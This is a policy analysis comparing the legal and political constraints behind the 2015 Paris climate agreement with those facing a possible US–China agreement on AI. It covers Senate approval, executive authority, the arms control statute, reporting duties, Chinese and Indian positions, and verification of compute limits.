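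Tingley and Tomz later found, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, that criticism from foreign countries moved American opinion towards keeping a Paris commitment. The effect was larger when the government had done part of what it promised than when it had done nothing. Public criticism may therefore be least useful in the cases that worried the sceptics most.

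People with experience of the negotiations are more optimistic. UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* describes an expert survey in which 77 per cent supported using the Agreement's reporting system to compare countries' efforts. Of all respondents, 57 per cent expected such comparisons to substantially affect climate policy in their own country. These answers lend some support to Stern's prediction, since they come from people who know how their governments make decisions. But they are only expectations, and people who helped build a system may be inclined to believe in it.

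These studies compare a pledge with no pledge, or a review with no review. Measuring what legal force adds would require comparing a binding pledge with an otherwise identical non-binding one, and governments have never provided that comparison. The Agreement's record shows that a binding duty does not guarantee compliance. Article 4.9 required every party to submit a new pledge in 2025, but only around two-thirds of countries had done so by the UN Environment Programme's report of October 2026. More than 180 had submitted pledges in 2015, when they had no legal duty to. The attention surrounding the Paris conference probably explains much of that difference, and some of the missing countries may just be late.

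### What the emissions gap can and cannot show

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a yearly estimate of how far countries' pledges fall short of the Agreement's temperature goals. In its October 2026 report, UNEP found that delivering the new pledges in full would cut global emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) compares this with the 45 per cent cut needed for the best remaining path to 1.5°C. Even on that path, warming would reach 1.7 to 1.8°C before falling back by the end of the century. UNEP says that countries have lost the chance to stay at 1.5°C without a larger overshoot.

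The emissions gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for the 1.5°C path and 6 billion for staying below 2°C. Total emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes. These figures come from UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The size of the gap depends partly on the choice of path. It would have been 25 billion tonnes against the 1.5°C scenario that UNEP used a year earlier, which is now out of reach.

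Most of this gap exists because governments pledged too little, not because their targets weren't binding. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that the world will warm by about 2.6°C this century if countries deliver their latest pledges in full. If they only continue their current policies, it will warm by 2.8°C. A legal duty to achieve the pledges would therefore have closed about 0.2°C of the gap, even if every country had obeyed it. Stern expected that such a duty would also have led some governments to pledge less.

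The gap is stronger evidence against letting each country choose its own target. Supporters of the design expected regular reviews and new rounds of pledges to raise ambition, and after ten years the pledges still fall far short of what the temperature goals require. But the alternative was to negotiate national targets, which governments had failed to do at Copenhagen. US policy has also added to the shortfall. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimated that the American withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of that year's improvement in projected warming.

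The Agreement may still have achieved something despite the gap. Global emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year after that. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, and notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. But some governments would have adopted those policies anyway, and cheaper solar panels would have sold without a treaty. Barrett and Dannenberg pointed out in 2016 that nobody would ever be able to observe what emissions would have been without the Agreement.

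## Which of the 2015 constraints would bear on a US–China AI agreement?

A treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would need the same two-thirds vote in the US Senate as a climate treaty, but most of what let Obama join the Paris agreement without that vote is missing for AI. The Senate has approved no AI treaty that a president could build on, and Congress has passed no AI law comparable to the Clean Air Act. A statute on arms control adds an obstacle that did not arise in Paris. China has raised concerns about development similar to those it raised about climate targets. India could not hold up a US–China deal, since it would not be a party. So far the American and Chinese governments have agreed on little more than talks, a channel for reporting incidents and some general statements about human control.

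### What the two governments have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but they signed no joint text and set up no way to verify compliance. The United States gave up little by agreeing, because its 2022 nuclear policy review had already committed it to keeping a human "in the loop" for such decisions.

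Official talks on AI safety then stopped for about two years, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). The two governments agreed on a new format when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The Chinese list of results, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026), includes a "communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange due in November. The White House list has the same two items, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

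The two lists differ at least in what they call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. A bigger problem is that, as Berkowitz points out, nobody has yet made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report by China's state news agency, says Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump also said, without giving details,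 that the two leaders had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed.

The day after the meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. This was the meeting's most specific result, but Voice of America reported that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks, and the Chinese report does not mention it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

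AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes Bessent describing the agreement in three different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes. He then said the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person to take part each time a drone chose a target, while the last might only require a person to approve the start of the operation.

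| Meeting | Subject | In writing? | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Yes, in each government's own account | How either side could check |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Yes, in two separate lists | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Keeping AI under human control | Yes, in China's account, as a remark by Xi | What either side would do |
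| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | No | Which decisions |

Nothing in the published wording suggests that either government meant to create a legal obligation. Trump therefore needed nobody's consent, just as Obama needed none for the Copenhagen Accord. The constraints of 2015 would start to matter if the two countries wanted a binding agreement.

### A vote in Congress

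Neither party has held two-thirds of the Senate's seats since the 1960s, so an Article II treaty on AI would need support from both. Congress could instead approve an agreement by an ordinary majority in each house.

In 2015 the president wanted a climate agreement that Congress would have rejected, whereas in 2026 members of Congress have proposed stricter rules for AI developers than the president has. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Trump resisted curbs when Xi called for safeguards at the White House in September. Democrats won the November elections and will take over Congress in January 2027. But the Senate can vote on a treaty only after a president has negotiated it, and a president who dislikes limits on AI is unlikely to negotiate one.

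An agreement with China would also avoid the main complaint in the Byrd-Hagel Resolution. The Senate objected in 1997 to a climate treaty that bound the United States and exempted China, and a two-country AI agreement would presumably bind both. The resolution's other condition, that a treaty must not seriously harm the US economy, would be harder to meet. AI companies and their investors could argue that limits on new models would cost far more than the duties in the Paris Agreement.

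Support for regulating AI companies at home may not extend to a deal with China. At hearings in early December 2026, members of both parties attacked Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Huang said he had been unaware of it. Senators who want American developers to accept government testing could still vote against a treaty if they thought China would cheat.

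### What a president could promise alone

A president who wanted to avoid a Senate vote would face the same three questions Obama did: whether a duty is procedural, whether the Senate has already approved a similar one, and whether the duty matches existing US law.

The Senate's earlier approval of the UNFCCC helped Obama on the second question, but AI has no comparable treaty. The closest is probably the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which the United States signed in September 2024. But the Senate has not consented to that convention, China has not signed it, and it was not designed to limit the most capable models.

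The lack of a parent treaty has one advantage for a president, because no administration has had reason to give senators an assurance about AI protocols like the one they received about climate protocols in 1992.

Procedural duties remain the easiest to accept. During the Cold War, presidents used their own authority to make binding agreements with the Soviet Union on crisis communication, without submitting them to the Senate as treaties. The two countries set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of an accident that could detonate a nuclear weapon. A binding duty to warn China about a dangerous AI incident would fit this practice.

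A president can promise to share what the government knows, but would find it harder to promise that the government will know enough about what happened. Private companies develop the leading American AI models, and no general federal law requires them to tell the government when something goes wrong. In a 2023 executive order, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report large training runs and the results of safety tests, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

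A president could rely on existing law most for commitments on exports. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government decide which advanced chips may leave the country and who may receive them. The Commerce Department used its powers again in November 2026 to further restrict China's access to AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. A president could therefore promise to refuse exports to an agreed list of buyers, or to license a particular chip, without further action from Congress.

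This argument resembles David Wirth's about the Clean Air Act, and it is stronger for export controls than his was for emissions. Bodansky objected that the government could adopt every planned measure and still miss an emission target. That objection does not apply to export licences, because the government itself grants or refuses them. But export law controls what leaves the United States, and places few limits on what American companies build at home.

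| Possible duty | Procedural? | In a treaty the Senate has approved? | Supported by existing federal law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the other country about a serious AI incident | Yes | No | Partly; the government may not have the information |
| Restrict exports of advanced chips | No | No | Yes |
| Test new models before their release | No | No | No law requires it |
| Limit the computing power used to train a model | No | No | No |

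The last two duties fail all three questions. A president might try to stretch an older statute to cover them, but under *West Virginia v. EPA* a limit on the leading AI companies would almost certainly need clear permission from Congress.

The White House has instead relied on agreements with companies. Its AI task force, known as the SI Force, has told the developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, and the companies accepted this voluntarily. Trump could tell Xi about the arrangement, but he would be unwise to make it a binding US commitment, because the United States would be in breach if a company later withdrew.

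### What the bills would add

Three proposals before Congress could fill part of this gap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

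The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original bill in July 2026 with bipartisan support. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would have required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that varied by developer size. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, has since revised it. Her version contains no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

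Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Both the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would leave testing to independent organisations.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would gain the power to order companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the "inputs" to developing them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

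The table shows what each bill might let a president promise another country. The final column is inferred from the domestic powers in each bill, using Wirth's rule that a statute can support an executive agreement without mentioning one.

| Bill | Main domestic power | International duty it could support |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations, with power to block dangerous models | To have advanced models evaluated and share the results |
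| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | To release no advanced model without a licence |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government testing, safety standards and limits on growth | To cap the inputs to training or slow the growth of capabilities |

A promise to license every advanced model would resemble the specific controls that the United States accepted in the Minamata Convention. So would a cap on computing power, which a regulator could impose company by company. A promise that no American model would exceed some level of ability would be closer to an emission target. The government could apply every rule and still break that promise, because developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do.

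The SAFE AI Act would supply the most authority. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until July 2028 even if Congress passed the act in January 2027. The act has one Republican backer, and Trump or his successor would have to sign it.

The recent record gives little reason to expect Congress to act quickly. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. For now, a president has to work with existing law, which does not cover the development of AI models the way the Clean Air Act covered power plants.

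### The statute on arms limitation

A federal statute sets a special rule for arms control agreements. An AI agreement might count as one, a concern Obama did not face with the Paris Agreement.

The rule dates from the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 and is now 22 U.S.C. 2573. It forbids action under that act or any other that would "obligate" the United States to reduce or limit its "Armed Forces or armaments" in "a militarily significant manner", except through an Article II treaty or "further affirmative legislation" from Congress. A president therefore could not accept an agreement within the statute's scope under existing authority, as Obama did with the Paris Agreement.

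In 1972, for example, Richard Nixon sent the Senate a treaty with the Soviet Union limiting anti-missile defences. He sent a separate five-year freeze on missile launchers to both houses of Congress, which approved it by joint resolution. When the freeze ran out in 1977, each country announced separately that it would keep to the limits for the time being. The Carter administration regarded its announcement as a statement of policy that did not legally bind the United States.

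Whether the statute reaches an AI agreement depends on three of its terms:

- **"Obligate".** A political commitment creates no legal obligation. The Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding therefore fall outside the statute, however important they are to the armed forces.
- **"Armed Forces or armaments".** A binding ban on a class of autonomous weapons would clearly count. A limit on training civilian chatbots probably would not, because a company's data centre is not an armament of the United States.
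- **"Militarily significant".** A promise to keep doing what the armed forces already do, such as leaving nuclear decisions to humans, would change little. A promise to have a person involved in every military decision that uses AI could change a great deal.

General-purpose models are the hardest case. The same model can write software for a bank and plan operations for the Pentagon, so a cap on training by companies would also limit the tools available to the armed forces a year or two later. Opponents could argue that this is in practice a limit on armaments. The administration could reply that Congress was thinking of missiles and troops in 1961, and that a law covering every technology useful in war would also cover computers and lorries. The administration has the better reading of the text, but its case would weaken if the agreement named military uses or if the Pentagon depended heavily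 on the models it covered.

A president might also argue that the statute restricts only action taken under an act of Congress, not action taken under the president's own constitutional powers. The text allows that reading, but a president who relied on it would risk defying a law, which is a weaker legal position than ignoring the resolutions that Obama faced.

Even the SAFE AI Act might not satisfy the statute, because it would authorise the government to regulate companies, not to limit the country's own weapons. The administration would be safer asking Congress for a specific vote on an agreement with serious military terms.

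As in 2015, a court would probably not settle the matter. An AI company forced to shrink a training run would have a better chance than a private citizen of getting a court to hear its case, but it would most likely challenge the domestic rule rather than the agreement behind it.

### Non-binding deals and the duty to report them

In 2015 a president could make a political commitment without telling Congress, because the Case-Zablocki Act required the government to send Congress the text of binding agreements only.

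Congress changed this in December 2022, in an amendment that took effect in September 2023. At least once a month, the State Department must now send the texts of binding agreements and "qualifying non-binding instruments" to the leaders of both houses and the two foreign affairs committees, and explain the legal authority for each. It must later publish most of them. A non-binding instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of either committee requests it in writing.

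A signed US–China document on AI would almost certainly qualify. The 2014 climate announcement by Obama and Xi probably would have too, had the amendment existed then. But the amendment gives Congress only information, not the power to block such a document. Its main effect would be political, since opponents could read the exact wording and question officials about it.

The reporting duty has two gaps that matter for AI. First, the amendment exempts non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The American and Chinese militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If the Pentagon signs a non-binding memorandum, the State Department may not have to report it, even if it covers accidents involving AI. Second, the duty applies only to instruments, and the understanding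 that Bessent described on television has no text to report.

A president who wants to avoid Congress therefore has a reason to keep commitments informal or leave them to the military. Other countries have less reason to rely on such commitments, because they may be unable to show what the United States promised.

### What China has said, and what others infer

China has no domestic obstacle comparable to the US Senate, so the constraints on it come from what its leaders want. The Communist Party controls the legislature, which formally approves important treaties. In 2016 the legislature's standing committee voted to ratify the Paris Agreement the same day Xi handed over China's acceptance.

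In its main statement on AI, the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi announced in October 2023, China uses "sovereignty" in a different sense from the one it had in the climate talks. China asks countries to respect one another's sovereignty when they supply AI products, and opposes using AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs. This is mainly a complaint about foreign influence inside China, and it does not rule out an agreed limit on what Chinese developers may build.

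Development is much more prominent. The initiative states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. It opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back, as well as supply-chain barriers, a clear reference to American restrictions on chips. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and China published an action plan that again stressed access for developing countries.

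China has said less officially about inspection. Its 2023 initiative supports testing AI systems and grading them by risk, but does not offer foreigners access to Chinese laboratories or data centres. China would probably resist such access, since it long resisted outside review of its emissions. Inspectors who examined how a company had trained a model could also learn commercial and military secrets, which a list of a country's emissions seldom contains. But this prediction rests on China's past conduct and interests, because its published AI texts do not list foreign inspection as a red line.

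Chinese commentators have been blunter than the official texts. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned before the September summit that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The account's posts are a useful guide to official suspicions, but they do not commit the government.

China can't argue from past harm as simply over AI as it did over rich countries' emissions in the climate talks, but it can argue that a freeze would lock in the American lead. Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own advanced chips, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese negotiator could quote him as evidence that the United States would use an agreement to stay ahead.

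A country that is behind may also gain from limits, because they slow the leader. This would help explain why Xi has called for safeguards while Trump has resisted them. A binding cap on carbon emissions threatened China's growth and offered it little in return. A cap on AI might also threaten its growth, but would hold back its main rival too. China might therefore accept firmer limits on AI than it did on emissions, provided they applied equally and came with some relief from export controls. Its leaders have not publicly offered such a deal.

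Chinese domestic law is also further along than American federal law in some respects. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer certain generative AI services to the public to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The Chinese cabinet put a general AI law on its legislative plans in 2023 and 2024 but did not produce one. Instead, the legislature added a short provision on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, and that provision took effect in January 2026. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

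These rules would make it easier for China to carry out an agreement, but would not show other countries that it was doing so, because the companies answer to Chinese regulators, who keep the files.

### Could India block a deal?

India could not block an agreement between the United States and China, because a treaty between two countries needs only their consent. India's influence over the Paris Agreement came partly from its emissions and partly from the fact that governments at UN climate conferences adopt texts by consensus. A large country that objects loudly enough can usually force a change, as India did at Durban in 2011.

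The same contrast exists in talks on military technology. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members also work by consensus. India has opposed a new binding treaty on the subject, and its opposition carries more weight in those talks than in the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2023 the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with India among the four against.

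India's stated interests in AI are similar to those it defended in the climate talks. It co-chaired the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where it and China signed a declaration on inclusive AI that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. It hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and emphasized poorer countries' access to AI.

A US–China agreement also could not impose duties on India, because under the Vienna Convention a treaty does not bind a country that has not consented to it. The two governments could still affect India without its consent by restricting chip exports. But if they wanted India to limit its own developers, they would have to bring India into the agreement. India could then ask for technology, money and lighter duties for countries that started later, as it did in the climate talks.

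## Would those constraints lead to the same design for AI?

If a president had to accept an AI agreement without Congress, the agreement would probably be softer than the Paris Agreement. But each country would fear that the other might cheat, which is a reason to want a stricter agreement, with binding limits and inspections. Paris's combination of binding procedures and non-binding targets falls between these two options. It suits AI less well than climate change, because a country that broke its promise on AI could gain an advantage over the other within months.

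### The case for a political commitment

The United States and China could exchange promises that have no legal force. Nine other governments did this on 9 November 2026, when they signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl. They committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results. They only recognised the value of exploring whether a joint mechanism for handling incidents would help.

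Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The developers among them committed to mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training. These companies could not have joined a treaty, because only states and international organisations can. Developers can therefore make commitments in a declaration before any new law is passed.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals researchers have made since 2023. Some of those researchers think a treaty isn't feasible for now, because the United States, China and the European Union compete with one another and regulate AI differently. They expect early progress to come from declarations and non-binding agreements, which could lead to firmer ones. An arrangement without a treaty could still restrict trade. Robert Trager and his co-authors propose an international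 body that would certify countries whose AI rules met its standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with the rest.

Critics doubt that promises are enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration lacked a means of enforcement. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argues that "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them" because companies and countries with stricter standards than their rivals fall behind.

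### The case for a Paris-type split

Under a Paris-type agreement, each country would have to publish its own AI safety goals and report on its progress, but would have no legal duty to meet them. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* argues for such an agreement because letting countries set their own targets broadened participation after Kyoto. A broad agreement on AI might also show that rivals can still cooperate.

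The article acknowledges that countries can pledge too little and rely on the efforts of others. It also says most experts who compare climate and AI would rather create a scientific body like the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change than a treaty.

Scholefield and colleagues describe a related proposal by José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas for a framework convention. Governments would first agree on general duties and institutions, then add detailed protocols, as they did with the UNFCCC and the Kyoto Protocol. The duties could be exact where governments already agree and looser elsewhere. To keep the convention from staying vague, Villalobos and Maas would list the planned protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them.

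The UNFCCC helped Obama join the Paris Agreement without a new Senate vote. A modest AI convention approved now might similarly help a future president join a later AI agreement, which is another argument for this design.

### The case for binding limits

People who want binding limits disagree about how strict they should be. The strictest plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable.

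They would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. They estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit to train its R1 model. They would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, which could otherwise produce stronger models within the limit. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for this, and suggest starting with measures to build confidence and transparency.

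Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would allow much more development. *AI 2040*, the group's announcement, describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the group's call for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. In the plan's scenario, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, pause development in 2035 once AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, according to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

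*total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Plan A an arms control deal under which both countries could take time to make their systems safe without worrying that the other was racing ahead. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half a deal, because it sets out how governments would see what computers were doing but has no procedures for deciding what to do next.

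Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold if they passed audits, and a network of government safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaties they review would set the threshold for regulation between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Governments could therefore agree to have a threshold and still argue for years about where to set it.

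### How many countries would have to join?

Climate negotiators accepted weak duties partly because they needed almost every country to take part, whereas an AI agreement could begin with just the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A US–China deal would therefore provide some time, but it would have to include more countries to last.

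Negotiators for two countries don't have to weaken a text until nearly 200 governments can accept it. But either country can prevent a deal, and China's record on nuclear arms control is discouraging. It has been resisting Trump's push for a three-way treaty with Russia, partly because its arsenal is smaller, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

China's resistance to limits on nuclear warheads weakens the argument that a country behind in AI would welcome limits because they slow the leader. Equal limits on warheads would restrain the United States and Russia more than China, but China may prefer to catch up first. It could take the same view of AI.

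### How quickly would cheating matter?

When a country misses its climate target, it adds slightly to warming over decades and harms itself along with everyone else. But secretly training a much stronger AI model could give a country an economic or military lead over its rival, so the rival needs to find out in time to respond.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled how long that time might be. In his main example, one country is six months ahead of the other. If the leader stops and the follower carries on, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it gets about 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's discoveries at first, but has less to copy as the gap closes.

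If both countries pause, they stop improving their models but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a country that starts cheating later can advance faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it cheated two years later. The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. Neither country will pay more for that monitoring than it gains from the pause.

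In the example, monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving its cost would extend the pause to 31.8 months, while verified safety research by both countries would extend it to 25.5 months. Both are well short of the five years in Plan A. Doubling the cost of monitoring would make the pause unworkable from the start. Even when cooperation is possible, the two countries may end up racing, because neither gains by stopping alone.

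These numbers are only illustrative. Gan assumed how much each country values the pause, and left out the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors in. But if a country could catch up in a year or less, reports every two years, as under the Paris Agreement, would come too late. The comparison with climate change would work better if AI progress were gradual and rivals quickly copied each other's advances, because a cheater would then gain only a small, brief lead.

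### Could anyone check without inspectors?

Outsiders can estimate a country's carbon emissions from fuel statistics without entering its power stations. They can also find large data centres in satellite images, but the images do not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses only the technical feasibility of ways to enforce a limit on computing power, including chip tracking, on-site inspections and export controls. It sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, though similar problems did the most to shape the Paris Agreement.

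Scher and colleagues think inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices. They would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (together worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be kept at monitored sites. They argue that voluntary declarations would not be enough because each country would assume the other was hiding chips.

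Better algorithms would make inspection harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years a developer would need only a ninth as much, so inspectors would have to watch much smaller groups of chips. A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement raised the extreme case in which both governments know of an algorithm so efficient that either could run superintelligent systems in secret. Inspecting large data centres would then give neither government much assurance.

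Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can help reveal a breach but cannot give either country a reason to stay in the agreement as technology and relative power change. Each country would also have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. He is right that inspectors cannot create political will, but two governments that both want a limit may still refuse one if neither can tell whether the other is complying.

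Both countries have accepted intrusive inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit industrial plants as well as military sites. An AI inspection might expose more valuable secrets, but the precedent shows that neither government always objects to foreign inspectors.

### Would the Senate approve a reciprocal treaty?

The best evidence that the Senate might approve binding limits on AI is New START, a 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START*. Thirteen Republicans voted for it, including Bob Corker, who questioned John Kerry five years later about bypassing the Senate on climate. Corker said the vote was "not even a close call".

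Inspection helped to win Senate support for New START, which would send American inspectors back to Russia. An earlier treaty had expired in December 2009, and one senator told colleagues that the United States had been without inspectors there for more than a year (Congressional Record, 2010). Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START* concludes that the 13 Republicans who voted for it found the national security arguments compelling. China and India had treated outside scrutiny as a threat in the climate talks, but senators could present it as protection against a rival.

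Obama still had to make concessions. His administration pledged an extra $10 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex, and he sent the Senate's Republican leader a letter of assurance on missile defence. The Senate rejected every proposed change to the treaty text, because Russia would have had to agree to any change, but added conditions on weapons funding to its own resolution. Even so, 26 of the 39 Republicans who voted opposed the treaty. Senators might demand similar concessions for an AI treaty, such as more money for military AI, and these could defeat part of the treaty's purpose.

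Reciprocity doesn't guarantee approval. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty applied the same ban to every party, and the Senate rejected it in 1999. A treaty also doesn't always need its own inspections to win approval. In 2003 the Senate approved another arms treaty with Russia 95 to 0 although it had no verification mechanism, but inspections under the older treaty were still running at the time.

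New START also limited weapons that governments owned, and it followed decades of nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow. An AI treaty would restrict private companies, and the United States and China would have no such history of talks to build on. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for restricting companies, because it opened private American plants to inspectors. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 in 1997.

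Some American conservatives might support an AI treaty. Before Xi's visit in September 2026, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Tech insiders are building bunkers* urged Trump to secure "a strong international agreement", but one article is little evidence of how senators would vote.

New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, say the United States and Russia reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. A political commitment had temporarily replaced a binding treaty with inspections.

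### Why the result could be softer or harder than Paris

Bodansky identified three grounds on which a president could accept a climate agreement without Congress. A president could rely on little beyond the first, the power to communicate with other governments, to accept an AI agreement. Even reporting, one of the firmest duties in the Paris Agreement, might therefore be only a recommendation in an AI agreement.

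A president who wanted a firmer agreement would probably have to ask Congress. The Paris split between binding procedures and nonbinding targets would then lose its main American advantage of avoiding a vote. Senators would also have less reason to settle for reporting requirements, because many would want proof that China was complying with any limit American companies had to accept. The president's limited authority makes a soft deal easier to reach, but such a deal is less useful when countries fear that others will cheat.

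A Paris-type split would still make sense as a first step. Congress might approve binding reporting duties before it was ready to approve a limit, and each country could learn how honestly the other reported. This resembles the early stages that Scher and colleagues suggest.

### Five sample clauses

These clauses are illustrative, and neither government has proposed them. Negotiators could write each one with "shall" or "should", or leave it out.

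1. Each country publishes a national AI safety plan and renews it every two years.
2. Each country reports training runs above an agreed size.
3. Each country notifies the other of serious AI incidents.
4. Each country keeps its developers below an agreed limit on computing power or capability.
5. Each country admits the other's inspectors to large data centres.

None of the five builds on a treaty that the Senate has approved, so a president would have to rely on the other two parts of the test: whether the duty is procedural and whether it matches existing US law.

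The United States and China could both accept a binding requirement ("shall") to write a national AI plan. A US president can order federal agencies to write one without new legislation. China already publishes plans for AI and would control the content of this one.

Reporting training runs would be a procedural duty, but the agreement would probably say that governments "should" do it, which is not legally binding. If the duty covered only what each government already knew, the United States might have little to report. China's government can more easily demand information from its companies, so it might have to reveal more and would object to the imbalance. It might also see the reports as a way for outsiders to judge its policies.

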